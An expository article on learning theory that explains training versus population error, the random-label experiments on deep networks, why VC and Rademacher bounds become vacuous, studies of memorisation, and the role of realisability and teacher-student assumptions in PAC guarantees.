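# Fitting Random Labels and Learning to Generalise: Realisability and Teacher-Student Assumptions in Learning Theory

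## What it means to fit a training set and what it means to generalise

Statistical learning theory studies how a program can learn a rule from examples, and when that rule will hold for new ones. The usual task is classification. A program receives a set of inputs, such as photographs, each with a label, such as "cat" or "dog". It returns a predictor, which is a function that assigns a label to any input, including inputs outside the set. A neural network is a widely used kind of predictor that computes its output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels.

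A predictor fits a training set if it matches the given labels, which is easy to check. The aim is for it to generalise, meaning to be right about new inputs, and a predictor can do one without the other. Experiments have shown that large neural networks can fit random labels, yet the same networks predict well after training on real labels. To explain the difference, theorists make assumptions about where labels come from. They may assume that some function the learning program could choose labels every input correctly (realisability), or that a small network, the "teacher", produced the labels.

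### Examples, errors and the gap between them

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, introduces the theory with an example. A visitor to an island has never eaten a papaya and wants to predict from colour and softness which ones in the market will be tasty. Colour and softness together form the input x, and the label y is 1 if the papaya is tasty and 0 if it is not. The visitor tastes n papayas to get a training set of n pairs (x, y).

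To predict the taste of papayas still in the market from those already eaten, we need an assumption that connects them. The standard one is that every example, old or new, is drawn independently from the same probability distribution D over pairs (x, y). Such examples are called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Because D is a distribution over pairs, it allows two papayas of the same colour and softness to differ in taste. The learner, which may be a program or a person, does not know D. Real samples often violate the i.i.d. assumption. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives the example of a voter survey, where some people are unreachable or decline to answer, and populations change over time. Learning theory mostly sets these problems aside, because hard questions remain even with a perfect sample.

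A predictor h now has two error rates:

- The **training error** is the fraction of the n training examples that h gets wrong.
- The **population error** is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a new example (x, y) from D.

Anyone with the training set can compute the training error. The population error is the one that matters, and computing it would require knowing D. The difference between them is the generalisation gap, so that

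population error = training error + generalisation gap.

Hardt and Recht call this a tautology, but a useful one, because it separates the task of making the training error small from that of keeping the gap small. Neither is enough alone. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 has a gap close to zero, because its error is about the same on the training set as on new data, but it is almost always useless.

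The opposite failure is memorisation. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that returns the recorded label if x is in the training set and 0 otherwise. Suppose papayas are spread evenly over a region of the colour–softness plane and the tasty ones fill exactly half of its area. The predictor has zero training error on any sample. But a new papaya almost never matches a recorded one exactly, so the predictor answers 0, and its population error is 1/2.

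An interpolator is a predictor with zero training error. The lookup predictor and the function that describes the island's papayas correctly are both interpolators. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that, for any training set, many classifiers fit it perfectly and disagree elsewhere. A learner therefore has to restrict its choice somehow. The functions it can return form its hypothesis class. The visitor might consider only rectangles in the colour–softness plane. For a neural network of a given architecture, the class contains every function that the network computes under some setting of its parameters.

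The capacity of a class is how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. One measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest d such that functions in the class can produce all 2^d labellings of some set of d inputs. Rules of the form "tasty if the softness is below a" have VC dimension 1. They can give a single papaya either label, depending on a, but for two papayas of different softness, no such rule labels the softer one tasty and the firmer one not tasty. Axis-aligned rectangles have VC dimension 4. The number of parameters does not determine capacity. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a family of functions built from sin(θx) that has a single parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension.

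### What a guarantee looks like

In practice, people estimate the population error with a test set, which consists of examples kept out of training. The predictor is fixed before it is tested, so it errs on each test example independently with probability equal to the population error. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the population error exceeds the error on n test examples by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.01, that is about 1.5 percentage points.

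The same calculation is invalid for the training error, because the learner used those examples to choose its predictor, which may happen to fit them and little else. Hardt and Recht identify this dependence on the data as the main difficulty in bounding the gap.

Theorems that deal with it usually take a form that goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, and that goes by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Such a theorem specifies a hypothesis class, an assumption about the labels, and a number of examples that depends on two tolerances, ε and δ. The conclusion is that, given that many examples,

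with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the population error is at most ε.

The number of examples has to suffice for every distribution that satisfies the assumption, since the learner does not know which one it faces. Both tolerances are unavoidable. On an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty, every one that the visitor tries could be bad, and δ allows for that possibility. We need ε because even a representative sample is finite and misses fine detail.

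### When the labels are coin flips

Suppose that the labels come from a fair die with k faces, thrown afresh for each example without regard to the input. Let h be any predictor at all, trained in any way. For a new example (x, y),

P(h(x) = y) = Σⱼ P(h(x) = j) · P(y = j)
= Σⱼ P(h(x) = j) · 1/k = 1/k.

The top line uses only the fact that the new label is independent of both the new input and the training set. The population error is therefore 1 − 1/k, which is 1/2 for two classes and 90% for ten. No property of h enters the calculation, so neither more data nor a better algorithm can help. If h is an interpolator, its generalisation gap is the whole of 1 − 1/k. (With an unfair coin, a learner can do better than 1/2 by always guessing the commoner label, but the input is still of no use to it.)

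"Random labels" can also mean labels read from a fixed table, filled in by flipping a coin once for every possible input. The table itself is then a perfect predictor, whereas under fresh flips the same input can turn up with different labels, and no function has a population error below 1/2. But the sample doesn't help a learner find the rest of the table, because the entries for unseen inputs came from separate flips. A theorem in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) rests on the fact that when the true function is chosen uniformly at random from all functions, any learner errs with probability exactly 1/2 on each input outside the sample.

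Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the fixed table to prove a "no-free-lunch" theorem. For any learning algorithm for two classes and any sample size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution that some function labels perfectly, but on which the algorithm has a population error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof considers all possible labellings of 2m inputs and pairs up those that differ only at a single unseen input. The algorithm receives the same training set for both labellings in a pair, so it makes the same prediction at that input and is wrong for exactly one of them, which gives an average error of 1/2 there. The algorithm's error on at least one labelling must be no lower than its average over all of them.

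The two meanings differ on inputs that the learner has already seen. A lookup predictor labels those inputs correctly if the table is fixed, but is still at chance if someone flips the coin again. This hardly matters for large input spaces. There are about a billion 30-bit inputs, so if all are equally likely, a thousand examples cover about a millionth of them, and memorising a fixed table lowers the expected error from 1/2 by only about 1/2,000,000. In small input spaces, the difference matters a good deal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that David Wolpert, who proved early no-free-lunch theorems, preferred to count only errors on unseen inputs, while most of learning theory counts errors on all inputs. Population error, as defined above, includes both seen and unseen inputs.

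### A worked example with eight inputs

*Learning From Data Homework # 1* (Abu-Mostafa, 2012), a problem set from a Caltech course, includes a question small enough to work through completely. The inputs are strings of three bits, so there are 2³ = 8 inputs and 2⁸ = 256 functions that assign each input a 0 or a 1. The learner receives labels for five distinct inputs. The table gives the homework's labels and, for comparison, labels that copy the middle bit.

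| Input | Homework labels | Middle-bit labels |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | unseen | unseen |
| 110 | unseen | unseen |
| 111 | unseen | unseen |

If the hypothesis class contains all 256 functions, five labels fix five entries of the truth table and leave three open, so 2³ = 8 functions fit, whatever the labels are. One function that fits the homework labels is parity, which outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. If the learner returns parity and any of the eight could be the true function, then on the three unseen inputs parity makes no errors in one case, one error in three cases, two in three cases and three in one case. That is 12 errors over eight cases, an average of 1.5 errors on three inputs, or an error rate of 1/2. The counts are the same for any other function the learner might return.

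A simple rule behind the labels does not help this learner generalise. With the middle-bit labels, eight functions again fit the five examples. The middle bit is one of them, but nothing in the examples favours it over the other seven.

The average of 1/2 depends on giving all the candidates equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has justified this weighting, and they quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who say it defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Their criticism does not affect the weaker conclusion that a learner needs some restriction or preference beyond the data, and that the same preference will work badly in some other situation.

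A smaller class contains only six functions, each of which outputs one of the three bits or its negation. Any two of these agree on at most four of the eight inputs. For instance, the first and second bits are equal in exactly four strings, and a bit never equals its own negation. Any two of the functions therefore differ on at least one of any five distinct inputs. If one of the six generated the labels on five inputs, it is the only one that fits them. For the middle-bit labels, the 0 on input 000 eliminates the three negations, the 0 on 001 eliminates the third bit, and the 1 on 010 eliminates the first. The remaining function, which copies the middle bit, correctly predicts 0, 1 and 1 on the unseen inputs.

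Now suppose the labels are coin flips. Five flips have 32 equally likely outcomes, and the six functions match six of them, so some function in the class fits with probability 6/32, just under 19%. A function that fits by luck predicts new flips no better than chance. More than four times out of five, though, no function fits, and the learner gets a warning because the training error is above zero.

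The homework labels set off the same warning, since even the best of the six functions gets two of the five examples wrong. But those labels need not be random, because parity produces them exactly. If parity is the true rule, each of the six functions is wrong on four of the eight possible inputs. A class too small to fit every labelling can also fail to fit labels that follow a rule.

A perfect fit gives a measurable amount of evidence for a rule. Suppose someone thinks, before seeing any labels, that they are equally likely to have come from one of the six functions or from a coin. With the class of six, a perfect fit is certain if a rule produced the labels and has probability 6/32 if a coin did, so it moves the odds on a rule from even to 32 to 6, a probability of about 84%. With the class of 256, a perfect fit is certain either way, so the odds stay even. The VC dimensions of the two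 classes are 2 and 8, and 8 is the maximum for eight inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write of classes that can produce any labelling of a set, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." A fit is informative only when it could easily have failed, which is not the case for a large neural network that fits random labels as readily as real ones.

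## What the random-label experiments found and what they rule out

The main evidence that large networks fit random labels comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they trained several standard image-classification networks of the time, each on real labels and again on random ones. They kept the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings the same.

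Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Two of the networks, small versions of Inception and AlexNet, were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters all over an image. The others were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Each of these networks had at least 24 parameters per training image. The team also trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The training algorithm was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the error on a small batch of examples.

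The table gives the errors without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

| Network and data | Real labels: training error | Real labels: test error | Random labels: training error | Random labels: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| MLP, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
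| MLP, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 0.47% | 40.20% | 4.80% | 99.89% |

Networks trained on random labels do no better than guessing on test data, with errors of 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. Zhang and colleagues had expected this training to fail or slow down greatly, but the networks still fit the labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor.

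The networks could do this because each image kept its random label throughout training. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the researchers reshuffled the random labels after every pass through ImageNet, and accuracy on those labels stayed at chance even for the training images.

Zhang and colleagues also altered the images. They shuffled the pixels in the same way for every image, shuffled them differently for each, or replaced them with random noise. Inception still fitted the training set. It began to fit noise images sooner than natural images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another. In another test, they randomised each label with probability p. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as p approached 1, so the networks were still using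 the signal that remained in the labels.

One possible explanation for good performance on real labels was regularisation, meaning measures against overfitting. On CIFAR-10, Inception had a test error of 10.95% with random cropping of the images and weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and 14.25% with neither. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where the error was 22.16% with all the regularisers and 40.20% with none, but 40.20% is still far below the 99.9% error expected from guessing. Regularisers also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of ImageNet's random labels. However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

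### Why the usual bounds become vacuous

These results bear directly on Rademacher complexity, a measure of capacity that appears in many generalisation bounds. Take two classes, written +1 and −1, and n training inputs. Let σ₁, …, σₙ be fair coin flips, each +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a hypothesis class H is

R = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

where the average E is over the coin flips. The product σᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 if h matches the coin and −1 if it does not. If h gets a fraction e of the coins wrong, the sum divided by n is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. Therefore

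R = 1 − 2 · E[ lowest training error in H on the labels σ ].

So R is 1 if H can fit every labelling, and close to 0 if even its best function barely beats chance on coin flips. A standard theorem then guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

population error ≤ training error + R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

When R = 1, the right-hand side is above 1. The bound is then vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 1 anyway.

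The bound still fails even though the experiments used ten classes and R is an average over all random labellings, not a fit to one. If we merge the ten classes into two groups of five, each random label becomes a fair coin flip, and a network that fits the original labels also fits the merged ones. Changing one merged label changes the maximum by at most 2/n, so the maximum is rarely far from its mean, R. By McDiarmid's inequality, a perfect fit to one random labelling of 50,000 images implies, at 99% confidence, that R is at least 0.986.

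Bounds based on the VC dimension are no more useful here. A class with VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of labellings of n inputs. If d were below about 24,700, the chance that any function in the class fitted 50,000 labels chosen by coin flips would be under 1%. Useful VC bounds need many more examples than the VC dimension, and here there are at most about twice as many.

The argument extends beyond these two measures. It needs four premises:

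1. The bound is valid for every distribution, including one with random labels.
2. Its value depends only on the hypothesis class, the inputs, the number of examples and the training error.
3. The network reaches zero training error on real and on random labels.
4. With ten equally likely random labels, the population error is 90%.

For random labels, a valid bound on test error must be at least 90%, except with the small probability that it fails. Everything that determines its value stays the same when real labels replace random ones, so the bound is at least 90% for real labels too, even though Inception's test error on them was 14%.

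Measures of the training algorithm that don't depend on the labels can't distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones either. For example, uniform stability is the most the loss on any example can change when one training example changes, across all training sets. Those include randomly labelled sets, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that uniform stability cannot distinguish the two cases.

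The theorems are still true. A bound of 90% on an error of 14% is correct but useless, and the same theorems give good guarantees for hypothesis classes too small to fit random labels. The argument also does not rule out bounds whose values depend on the labels, because they violate its second premise. Such a bound might use the size of the trained parameters or the margin by which the network scores the correct label above the others.

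PAC-Bayes bounds can also differ between real and random labels, even if the class contains perfect fits for both. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over functions that is chosen before seeing the data, and they are tighter when the functions that fit the training labels have more prior probability. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports relatively tight bounds of this kind on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

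### Counting only the functions that training reaches

The estimate of R stands even if we exclude functions that a network can compute but SGD never finds, of which there may be many. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines the effective capacity of a learning algorithm as the set of functions that it can return on some dataset. Zhang and colleagues found their fits with SGD, so those fits belong to this set.

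Counting only the functions that SGD returns on typical samples from one particular distribution strengthens the reply, because it excludes fits to random labels. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that even this restriction may not be enough for uniform convergence to explain generalisation. Uniform convergence, which VC and Rademacher bounds rely on, requires training and population error to be close for all functions in a class at once.

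They constructed an example in which a linear classifier learns well. Each input has a short signal part, 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/n. It also has a noise part z, made of D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, so that its squared length is close to 32. D is much larger than n. Starting from zero, one step of gradient descent gives the signal part the weights 2nu and the noise part the weights Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ. The classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum. Multiplying that sum by the correct label gives a score that is positive when the prediction is right:

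- On a new example, the signal contributes 2n · 2 · (1/n) = 4. The new noise is almost perpendicular to the training noise and contributes about 0, so the score is about 4.
- On a training example, the classifier has stored the noise, which contributes about 32. The score is about 36.
- On a training example with its noise reversed, from z to −z, the score is about 4 − 32 = −28.

The classifier thus has a population error near 0 but gets the whole reversed training set wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is as probable as the original. A uniform bound may fail on training sets with total probability δ, but with probability at least 1 − 2δ, neither the original set nor its reversal is among them. The bound must then hold for this classifier on the reversed set, where its training and population errors differ by almost 1. The bound is therefore vacuous, even though the class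 contains only good classifiers and the labels follow a simple linear rule.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a trained neural network. Their inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the task was to tell which sphere an input came from. The test error of a network with 100,000 hidden neurons fell as the training set grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. Its decision boundary bulged around the training points but ran between the spheres almost everywhere else.

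They also checked published bounds that do depend on the trained parameters. For five-layer networks on MNIST, trained on one example at a time, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With larger batches the bounds behaved better.

This result is limited to two-sided bounds on the generalisation gap, although Nagarajan and Kolter extend it to existing PAC-Bayes bounds in their examples. It does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. It is consistent with the classical theorem that a class is learnable under every distribution only if uniform convergence holds. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, that theorem does not guarantee that uniform convergence can explain how a particular algorithm generalises on a particular distribution.

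Researchers still disagree about how much this result undermined generalisation theory. *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a devastating blow" to attempts to repair the theory after 2016, and says that nobody has yet produced a bound that explains generalisation in practice. Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argues that the behaviour of large networks is not especially mysterious, since PAC-Bayes bounds and related older tools can already account for it. The constructed examples do not settle the disagreement, because they prove that uniform convergence can fail when learning succeeds, but not that every useful bound fails for the networks and images people care about. Attempts to explain generalisation continue, including a theory for fully connected networks from Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural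 Networks*.

### Why no bound is tight for every distribution

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found*, proved a limit on any method that estimates the population error from the training set and the learned function. The limit does not depend on uniform convergence. A bound is uniformly tight if it comes close to the true population error for every algorithm and every distribution.

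Suppose a class can produce all labellings of d equally likely inputs, and a learner returns a function h from the class that fits a training set of at most d/2 examples. If h is the true function, its population error is 0. If the learner instead picked h arbitrarily from the many functions that fit, h is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its population error is about 1/4 or more. An estimator of this error receives the same h and training set in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is off by at least about 1/8 in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that any estimator makes errors like this on a large share of algorithms and distributions, including when the inputs are a fixed set of natural images, if nothing restricts how the labels relate to the images.

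In both cases, some function in the class labels every input correctly. So realisability does not make a tight bound possible when the class is this rich.

Knowing the algorithm only partly helps in estimating its population error. A parity function computes the parity of some subset of the input bits. Any two of these functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the true function is a parity, a learner that returns a parity has a population error of either 0 or 1/2. A learner that prefers certain parities, and returns one whenever it fits the training set, does well when its preference is right. But with fewer examples than bits, a preferred parity may fit even though another one is true, so the training set can't always show whether the error is 0 or 1/2. Gastpar and colleagues prove that for some true parity, any estimator misses the learner's population error by at least 1/4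 with probability at least 14%.

A separate test set still measures the error well, but it does not explain why the network generalised. For a tight bound that does explain this, Gastpar and colleagues recommend that theorists state which distributions they are considering or make an explicit assumption about the algorithm. Assuming that a small teacher produced the labels is one way to restrict the distributions. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may not care about uniform tightness, since a bound can be tight in the cases of practical interest and loose elsewhere.

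### How training on real labels differs

Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can memorise, but not whether they do so on real data. Arpit and colleagues looked for differences between training on real data and training on noise. They trained an MLP for a single pass from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the images with noise, the examples were about equally hard, as one would expect if the network had to learn each separately.

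They also trained networks on partly random labels. Accuracy on held-out real examples peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, and then fell. The networks apparently learned patterns that many examples share before they memorised the exceptions. As they memorised, their predictions became more sensitive to tiny changes in the input, which suggests that the function they had learned was becoming more complicated. Dropout could slow the memorisation of random labels considerably with little loss of accuracy on real ones. This qualifies the earlier finding on regularisers. They may not stop a network from memorising, but their effect on random labels can be very different from their effect on real ones.

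Training several networks on the same data shows another difference between real and random labels. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, summed it up as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested this with 20 convolutional networks per condition on CIFAR-10, each from its own random starting point. Networks trained on real labels mostly agreed about new images. Networks trained on the same random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. This fits the counting in the three-bit example, where many functions match the training labels and the data give no reason to prefer any of them.

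Networks do not memorise simply by storing each example separately. Attri and Guth measured how many passes their networks needed to fit 95% of the training set. By their fitted curve, random labels took about 59 passes with 3,125 images but only about 36 with 50,000. Real labels took about 34 and 12 passes, respectively. The fall for random labels is odd because one image's label holds no information about another's, and Attri and Guth do not know the cause. Arpit and colleagues had found that more examples required more passes, especially for noise. They used MLPs on MNIST, so the fall may depend on the network and the training settings. In Attri and Guth's 2026 experiments, it also weakened or disappeared for noise images when the batch size and learning rate grew with the dataset.

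Networks can learn something useful from random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. In many settings, it learned the second set faster than a freshly initialised network did, whether the new labels were real or random. The speed-up comes mostly from the structure of the inputs. Natural images vary more in some directions, called principal components, than in others, and the first layer's weights come to vary along the same directions. Maennel and colleagues proved this alignment for Gaussian inputs and observed it in image data. When they drew new first-layer weights with the same pattern of variation, a simple network regained nearly all of the speed-up.

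The benefit was faster training, but final test accuracy on real labels was lower in the main example. In some settings, the first round of training even slowed the second, because many neurons in the later layers had become too specialised and stopped responding to new images.

In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024), Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues measured how much data a network can fit by training it on larger and larger samples until it no longer reached zero training error. They checked each time that training had reached a minimum. Networks fitted far fewer examples with random labels than with real ones, and usually fewer than they had parameters. Convolutional networks could fit more real examples than they had parameters. The reply about effective capacity was therefore partly right. Trained networks are less flexible than their parameter counts suggest,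 but the 2016 networks were still flexible enough to memorise CIFAR-10.

The size of this advantage for real labels also predicted generalisation. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, networks with a larger percentage advantage had a smaller generalisation gap, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for MLPs. Some correlation is expected because good generalisation makes real data easier to fit. A network that already predicts new examples correctly has little left to learn when they are added to the training set. The correlation is therefore better evidence that real labels contain patterns the network can use than an explanation of why the network finds them.

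## Realisability: assuming that some function in the class is correct

The classical way to restrict the distributions is to assume that the hypothesis class contains a correct function. A distribution D over pairs (x, y) is realisable by a class H if some function h* in H has a population error of zero:

P(h*(x) ≠ y) = 0 for a new example (x, y) from D.

In the papaya island example, if H is the class of axis-aligned rectangles in the colour–softness plane, realisability means that some rectangle contains every tasty papaya and no others. The learner may assume that h* exists but does not know which function it is. Since h* is never wrong on examples from D, it fits any training set drawn from D with probability 1. A learner that minimises the training error over H therefore returns an interpolator.

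*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) uses a slightly weaker definition, which only requires H to contain functions with population errors as close to zero as one likes. Suppose every papaya is bad, softness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and H contains the rules "tasty if the softness is below a" for every a above 0. Each rule has a positive error, but the error approaches zero as a does, so H meets only the weaker definition. The two definitions agree for finite classes.

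The function h* only has to be right about inputs that occur. If the island has no papayas that are both red and firm, h* can be wrong about those. A guarantee that holds for every distribution needs a stronger assumption, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. Let C be the set of possible true functions. A single function in H that matches the true function under every distribution must match it at every input, because a distribution could put all its probability on an input where they differ. Realisability for all distributions therefore means that H contains C.

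### Conditions that resemble realisability

Hanneke and Moran also call a training set realisable when some function in H fits it, which is a much weaker property. A large enough network can fit any training set without contradictory labels. Along almost any direction, the n distinct inputs fall at n different positions. A network with one hidden layer can compute an input's position along such a direction and fit a piecewise linear function of that position through the n labels, using about one neuron per bend. Polynomials can also fit any such training set. An exercise by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David asks for a polynomial that reproduces the lookup predictor. One solution is minus the product of the squared distances from x to each training input labelled 1, which is zero at those inputs and negative everywhere else.

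If no function in H fits the training set, then D is not realisable. But if H could have fitted any labels, even ones chosen by coin flips, a perfect fit does not show that D is realisable.

A second condition similar to realisability is that the labels are noiseless, meaning that the input determines the label. Realisability also requires the rule that maps inputs to labels to belong to H. For example, labels given by the parity of three bits are noiseless, but the class of six functions that each output one bit or its negation does not contain parity.

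A distribution is approximately realisable if the best function in H has a small population error, such as 1%. Theorists sometimes choose H with this in mind. Diochnos describes ε-covers, sets of functions that contain, for every possible target function, at least one function that disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

A proper learner must return a function from the class assumed to contain the correct one, while an improper learner may return a function outside that class. This freedom can make learning much easier. *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994) mentions rules that hold when all the conditions on at least one of k lists are met, which can be learned efficiently if the learner may return formulas from a richer class. A large student network trained on labels from a small teacher is also an improper learner of the teacher's class.

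Statisticians have a related notion, the well-specified model. A statistical model is a set of probability distributions, and it is well specified if it contains the true distribution. The labels can still be noisy. If a rectangle determines the labels and someone then flips 10% of them at random, no rectangle has zero error, but a model that combines rectangles with an unknown flipping rate is well specified. Some authors also call this realisability. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) use the name for the assumption that the model contains a function whose expected loss is the lowest any function could achieve, even if that loss is above zero.

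### The finite-class theorem

Realisability leads to a simple guarantee when H is finite. Suppose that D is realisable by H and that the number of examples satisfies

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where |H| is the number of functions in H. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolator in H has a population error of at most ε. The proof in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David takes three steps:

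1. Call a function bad if its population error is above ε. A bad function labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).
2. H contains at most |H| bad functions. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most |H|e^(−εn).
3. This is at most δ when n satisfies the condition above. So with probability at least 1 − δ no bad function fits, and every interpolator in H has an error of at most ε.

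The number of examples grows with the logarithm of the class size. At ε = 0.01, doubling the class costs only 69 more examples.

None of the three steps uses realisability. The assumption only guarantees that an interpolator exists. If someone fixes a small class in advance and finds a function in it that fits every example in a large enough sample, they can trust the function whether or not they assumed realisability. When the labels are coin flips, every function is bad, so the same calculation shows that a small class will almost certainly fail to fit them.

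Infinite classes can also be learned. For example, there are infinitely many rectangles in the plane, but a learner that returns the smallest rectangle around the tasty papayas needs only 4 ln(4/δ)/ε examples, or about 2,400 for ε = δ = 0.01. Its rectangle lies inside the true one, so it can only be wrong in the margin between them. To bound this error, we can mark off four strips along the inner edges of the true rectangle, each with probability ε/4. If the sample has a papaya in every strip, the margin lies within the strips and the error is at most ε. The probability that the sample misses at least one strip is at most 4(1 − ε/4)ⁿ, which is at most δ when n ≥ 4 ln(4/δ)/ε. For infinite classes in general, the VC dimension replaces ln|H|, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

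Without realisability, we can only ask the learner to do nearly as well as the best function in H. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that

n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

examples suffice for this. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training and population errors then differ by at most ε/2 for every function in H. The function with the lowest training error can therefore be at most ε worse than the best one.

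The table compares the two bounds for inputs of 30 bits, with ε = δ = 0.01.

| Hypothesis class | Number of functions | Examples if realisable | Examples without the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit or its negation | 60 | 870 | 190,000 |
| Functions with a 1,000-bit description in a fixed code | up to 2^1000 | 70,000 | 14 million |
| All functions | 2^(2^30) | 74 billion | 15 trillion |

The bound without the assumption is about 200 times higher because it also covers cases where the functions are harder to compare. If a perfect function exists, a single error rules another function out, and a function with an error rate of 1% makes its first mistake after about 100 examples on average. But if the best function has an error rate of 30% and a rival has 31%, the better one's measured error on n examples has a standard deviation of √(0.3 · 0.7/n). This falls to one percentage point,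 the gap between the two functions, only at n = 2,100, and choosing reliably between them takes several times as many examples.

The 1/ε² is unavoidable in the worst case. *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) cites a 1996 lower bound of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. But if the best function has a small error p, the standard deviation of its empirical error is only about √(p/n), so approximate realisability gives much of the same reduction in sample size.

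### A correct function in a huge class

The class of all functions on 30-bit inputs contains a correct one whenever the input determines the label. Realisability in this class is therefore a very weak assumption, and the theorem requires 74 billion examples, far more than the roughly 1.07 billion different inputs. Even a table of labels filled in once by coin flips is realisable in this class, so the assumption does not distinguish a rule from a random table and does not help with generalising. In a class of 2^1000 functions, realisability is a strong claim about the world, and about 70,000 examples are enough.

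The no-free-lunch theorem confirms that a better proof could not guarantee learning from few examples with the huge class, because the distributions used in the theorem are all realisable there. For 30-bit inputs, every learner that sees fewer than about 537 million examples fails on at least one such distribution. Yet the task itself need not be hard. If someone had guessed a class of 60 functions containing the true one, then by the finite-class theorem 49 examples would be enough to get an error of at most 1/8, the no-free-lunch theorem's threshold for failure, with probability at least 6/7. The finite-class theorem does not provide a way to make such a guess.

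Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe the choice of class as a trade-off between two parts of the learner's population error. The first is the error of the best function in H, and the second is how much worse the learner does than that function. Enlarging H can reduce the first part but usually increases the second. Realisability assumes that the first part is zero, so the population error is small only if the second part is small.

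The class of functions that a large network can compute is too large for the finite-class theorem to give a useful guarantee at practical sample sizes. If a computer stores each parameter in 64 bits, a network with p parameters can compute at most 2^(64p) functions. For an error of 1%, the theorem then requires about 4,400 examples per parameter, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained had at least 24 parameters per example. Assuming that some setting of such a network's parameters labels all images correctly is therefore not enough for this theorem to guarantee generalisation. Assuming that a small teacher produced the labels is stronger, and it can help even when the student is large, if the bound uses the probability of functions under a prior instead of their number.

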